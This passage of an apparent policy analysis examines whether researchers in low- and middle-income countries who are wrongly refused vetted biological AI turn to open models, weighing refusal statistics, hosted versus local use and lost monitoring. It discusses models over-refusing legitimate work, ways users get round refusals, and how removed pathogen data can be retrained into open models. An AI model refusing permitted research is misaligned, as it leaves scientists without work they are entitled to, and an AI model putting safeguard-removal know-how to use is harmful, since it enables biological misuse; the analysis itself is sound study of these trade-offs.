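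None of these figures is for biology, where the gap could be wider or narrower. They also compare models at their best, but a researcher whose requests are refused has to compare an open model with what the closed one will still do. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. A biologist may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker open model that answers their questions.

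Open models are weaker substitutes for the most capable restricted systems. A virologist can get a good explanation of a laboratory method from DeepSeek. A team that needs working protein designs may lose much more without access to Mythos, but nobody has published a test comparing restricted biology models with open ones on the tasks that refused applicants planned.

### Specialised tools that are already open

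Researchers rarely need vetting to use models trained on biological data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API. Developers had published the code for running 58% of the models and the trained weights for 23%. A language model extracted most details in the dataset, and only the 72 most notable models were checked fully by hand.

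The gap between those two percentages matters to researchers with few resources, because anyone who gets code without weights must still train the model. About 46% of developers share their training data too, but training takes computing power that a small laboratory may lack. Many tools that look open are therefore not ready to use.

Of all the models, 3.2% have safeguards, about the same share as in the older study of 375 tools. The share is 95% among frontier language models, which are large general-purpose systems, and 1.4% among the rest. Some of the models in that 1.4%, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, leave certain pathogen sequences out of their training data. Someone with the weights and the missing sequences can undo this safeguard by training the model further.

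RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in their Global Risk Index that most biological AI tools with high misuse potential are open source. The team identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated red, the highest level of concern. The open-source majority is therefore about eight tools, which is enough to worry about but too few to support a precise percentage for the whole field.

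A scientist who uses one of these tools has not necessarily been refused by an operator. Adapting open models is ordinary practice in biology, including at universities that could pass any vetting. Epoch AI counted 253 models that developers adapted from existing ones, including 58 built on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Treating everyone who downloads a model as someone an operator had refused would therefore greatly overstate displacement.

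### Reaching a model and running one

"Open model" can refer to three quite different arrangements, and only one of them clearly removes outside oversight.

| How the researcher uses it | What the researcher needs | Who could monitor the requests | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's chatbot | A phone or computer and an internet connection | The developer | The developer |
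| Another company that hosts the model | An account, a way to pay and some technical skill | The host and any service that passes on the requests | The host or that service |
| The laboratory's own computer | Suitable hardware and someone to install the model | Only the laboratory | Nobody outside it |

Constantinides and Quick used the second route. They reached the open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting them, and the whole comparison cost $4.59. The Nigerian researcher does not say how the laboratory used DeepSeek, but the obvious way is through the company's chatbot. Either use may have been screened, meaning that someone checked the user or monitored the requests, because a host can keep records and refuse questions. There is no public evidence about whether these hosts watch for biological misuse, or whether they would tell anyone if they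 found it.

Carter and Butchello argue that using open weights requires computers and skilled staff. This is a strong objection for local use of the best general-purpose models, which are far too large for an ordinary laboratory computer. It is weaker for smaller models, since Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Most specialised biology models are also small.

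Hosting removes much of the hardware problem, as DeepSeek's five-cent answer suggests. Researchers still need a reliable connection, an accepted payment card and the skill to judge the answer. Interviewees in the NTI project cited Galaxy, an online hub of bioinformatics tools for biologists, as an example of wider access. Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap also offer biological AI tools through simple interfaces. A refused researcher might use a platform like these instead of running a model alone, and the platform may ask for registration and can observe use.

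Of the three invented applicants, B, the bioinformatician in Kenya, could most easily run a local model. B probably has the skill to install one and may have a suitable computer. Applicant A, the virologist in Nigeria, would more likely use a hosted chatbot. Applicant C is in Iran, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve, and so has the strongest reason to look for a Chinese chatbot.

Figures on general use fit that expectation. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates how many people use AI products, based on data from Microsoft's own software and adjusted for each country. It put DeepSeek's market share at 49% in Cuba (ClickOrlando, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, 2026) and noted high use in several places where US services face restrictions. Its share was about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia,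 Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger (Republic World, 2026).

Restrictions are only one possible cause of DeepSeek's use. Its share was often higher where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones, so some people may use it because it came with the device. US companies serve Uganda, so blocked access cannot explain DeepSeek's use there. In Iran, other products held about three-quarters of the market, and these might include American ones that people reach by hiding their location.

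These are also shares of a small number of users. Microsoft's estimates for early 2026, reported by iAfrica, put overall AI use at 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and below 8% in Ethiopia and Uganda. If 8% of a country's people used AI and 14% of those users used DeepSeek, about 1% of the population would use DeepSeek. Biologists surely use AI more than the average person, but Microsoft did not count them separately. The estimates show that Chinese open models are available and used in LMICs, but they do not show that scientists who were refused access to other models have moved to them.

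### An invented calculation

A simple formula shows which numbers matter:

displaced users = applicants × wrongful-refusal rate × share who switch

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 applications from high-income countries and 200 from LMICs, all from legitimate users. These figures and the rates in the table are invented.

| | High-income countries | LMICs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
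| Wrongful-refusal rate | 5% | 40% |
| Wrongly refused | 50 | 80 |
| Share who switch | 50% | 50% |
| Displaced users | 25 | 40 |

LMIC scientists make up one-sixth of the applicants but about 62% of the displaced users, so they are eight times as likely to be displaced as other applicants. An operator that looked only at its overall refusal rate of just under 11% would miss this disparity.

The result is sensitive to the share of refused scientists who switch to open models, which is the least known of the three numbers. If only 10% of refused LMIC scientists could use a suitable open model, because the rest lacked computers, connections or money, 8 would switch, fewer than in the high-income group. The two groups would be equal at about 31%. Carter and Butchello's objection therefore affects the size of the security problem, but it also implies a worse fairness problem, because at 10% the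 other 72 refused scientists would have no substitute.

Reducing wrongful refusals has a more predictable effect than trying to influence what refused scientists do. If the operator halved the LMIC wrongful refusal rate to 20%, by accepting other evidence or offering hosted access that requires less proof, displacement would fall from 40 to 20.

The formula leaves out people who never apply. If a country list or an intimidating form deterred another 300 LMIC scientists, and half of them used an open model instead, that would add 150 people to the 40 who switched after a refusal. The formula can also overcount. If 15 of the 40 were already using DeepSeek for the same work, the refusal changed the behaviour of only 25. An estimate of displacement has to compare what refused scientists did with what they would have done if approved.

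### What a move does to oversight and risk

Legitimate researchers who turn to open models because they were excluded still have a lawful scientific purpose. The Lassa researcher who turned to DeepSeek, for example, still wanted to develop a vaccine. Counting these researchers as a biosecurity threat would treat them as the people vetting is meant to stop.

The danger from malicious users exists whether or not honest researchers switch to open models. SecureBio found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in its test, gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to the general public. Using six models instead of one raised the total only to 388, so a malicious user would gain little by trying several. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, refused 47.1% of the questions. But SecureBio did not check whether the answers were correct or useful,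 so these figures are an upper limit on the information a user could obtain and do not measure harm.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. That argument is stronger for textbook knowledge than for new capabilities. If open models will take another six months to match something a restricted model can do, vetting denies that capability to malicious users until then. Whether the delay justifies wrongly refusing 80 scientists depends on how dangerous the capability is and what defenders do with the time.

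Pushing researchers to open models could still raise risk indirectly. If a scientist whom an operator refused ran a model locally, no host could spot a stolen account or a change of purpose. A well-designed hosted tool could also warn an inexperienced user about an unsafe experiment, which matters most where a university has no biosafety committee. Both mechanisms are plausible, but no public record shows a refused user involved in an incident that a host's monitoring would have prevented.

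Over the longer term, scientists who get used to working around safeguards may also stop reporting problems to the companies that run them, and may advise their students to do the same. Developers with weak safeguards would gain users and feedback. A few dozen biologists would make very little difference to a company like DeepSeek, but they could make a considerable difference to a small platform that serves mainly biologists.

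Moving to open models has some benefits. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers keeps unpublished outbreak data inside the country and cannot lose access overnight the way users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. An LMIC government might encourage local models for those reasons even if every foreign operator approved its scientists. Vetting has not pushed out a researcher who chooses a local model for privacy or reliability, but outside monitoring is still lost.

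### Survey and log data that would settle the question

No public survey has followed applicants who were refused access to biological AI. In the simplest study, an operator would contact a random sample of approved and refused applicants three months after the decision. Researchers would ask which models each person had used, for what work, and whether through a hosted service or on their own computer. The sample should include approved applicants for comparison because many of them also use open models. If 60% of refused scientists and 45% of similar approved scientists used one, the refusal might explain only the difference of 15 percentage points.

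The two groups would have to be alike in other ways, but they may not be, because operators have reasons for refusing people. Comparing borderline cases would be fairer. If a lower-risk tool had more qualified applicants than places, the operator could choose among them by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away. OpenAI has warned that it cannot admit everyone eligible for the GPT-Rosalind preview, so such shortages already exist. A lottery would be much harder to justify for a tool that could help someone design a dangerous virus.

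A single operator may not have refused enough applicants for a survey to compare the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% of one group switching and 50% of the other, the survey would need answers from about 90 refused applicants in each. The invented operator refused only 50 high-income and 80 LMIC scientists. Several operators would have to pool their data, preferably through an independent body so that applicants did not fear that an honest answer would hurt their next application.

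Surveys of applicants would miss everyone who was deterred from applying. A broader survey could recruit through universities, professional societies and community laboratories in LMICs, and ask respondents what they did the last time an AI model blocked their legitimate work. They might have rephrased the question, tried an older model, applied for vetting, asked a colleague abroad, switched to an open model or given up. This is better than asking what they would do, because people can easily threaten to switch and may underestimate the effort it takes.

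The answers could be checked against usage logs. After an AI company adds a country to its supported list, a service such as OpenRouter could measure whether biology requests from that country to open models fall, compared with those from similar countries whose status did not change. The June suspension of Fable 5 would be a poor test because the model had been available for only three days, so few laboratories could have come to depend on it. Hosts would need to classify requests without exposing unpublished research, and could publish only totals for countries with enough users to protect individuals.

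Logs cannot cover a model running on a laboratory's own computer, which is the use with the least outside oversight. Estimates of this use would have to come from asking scientists, some of whom may have reasons not to disclose it.
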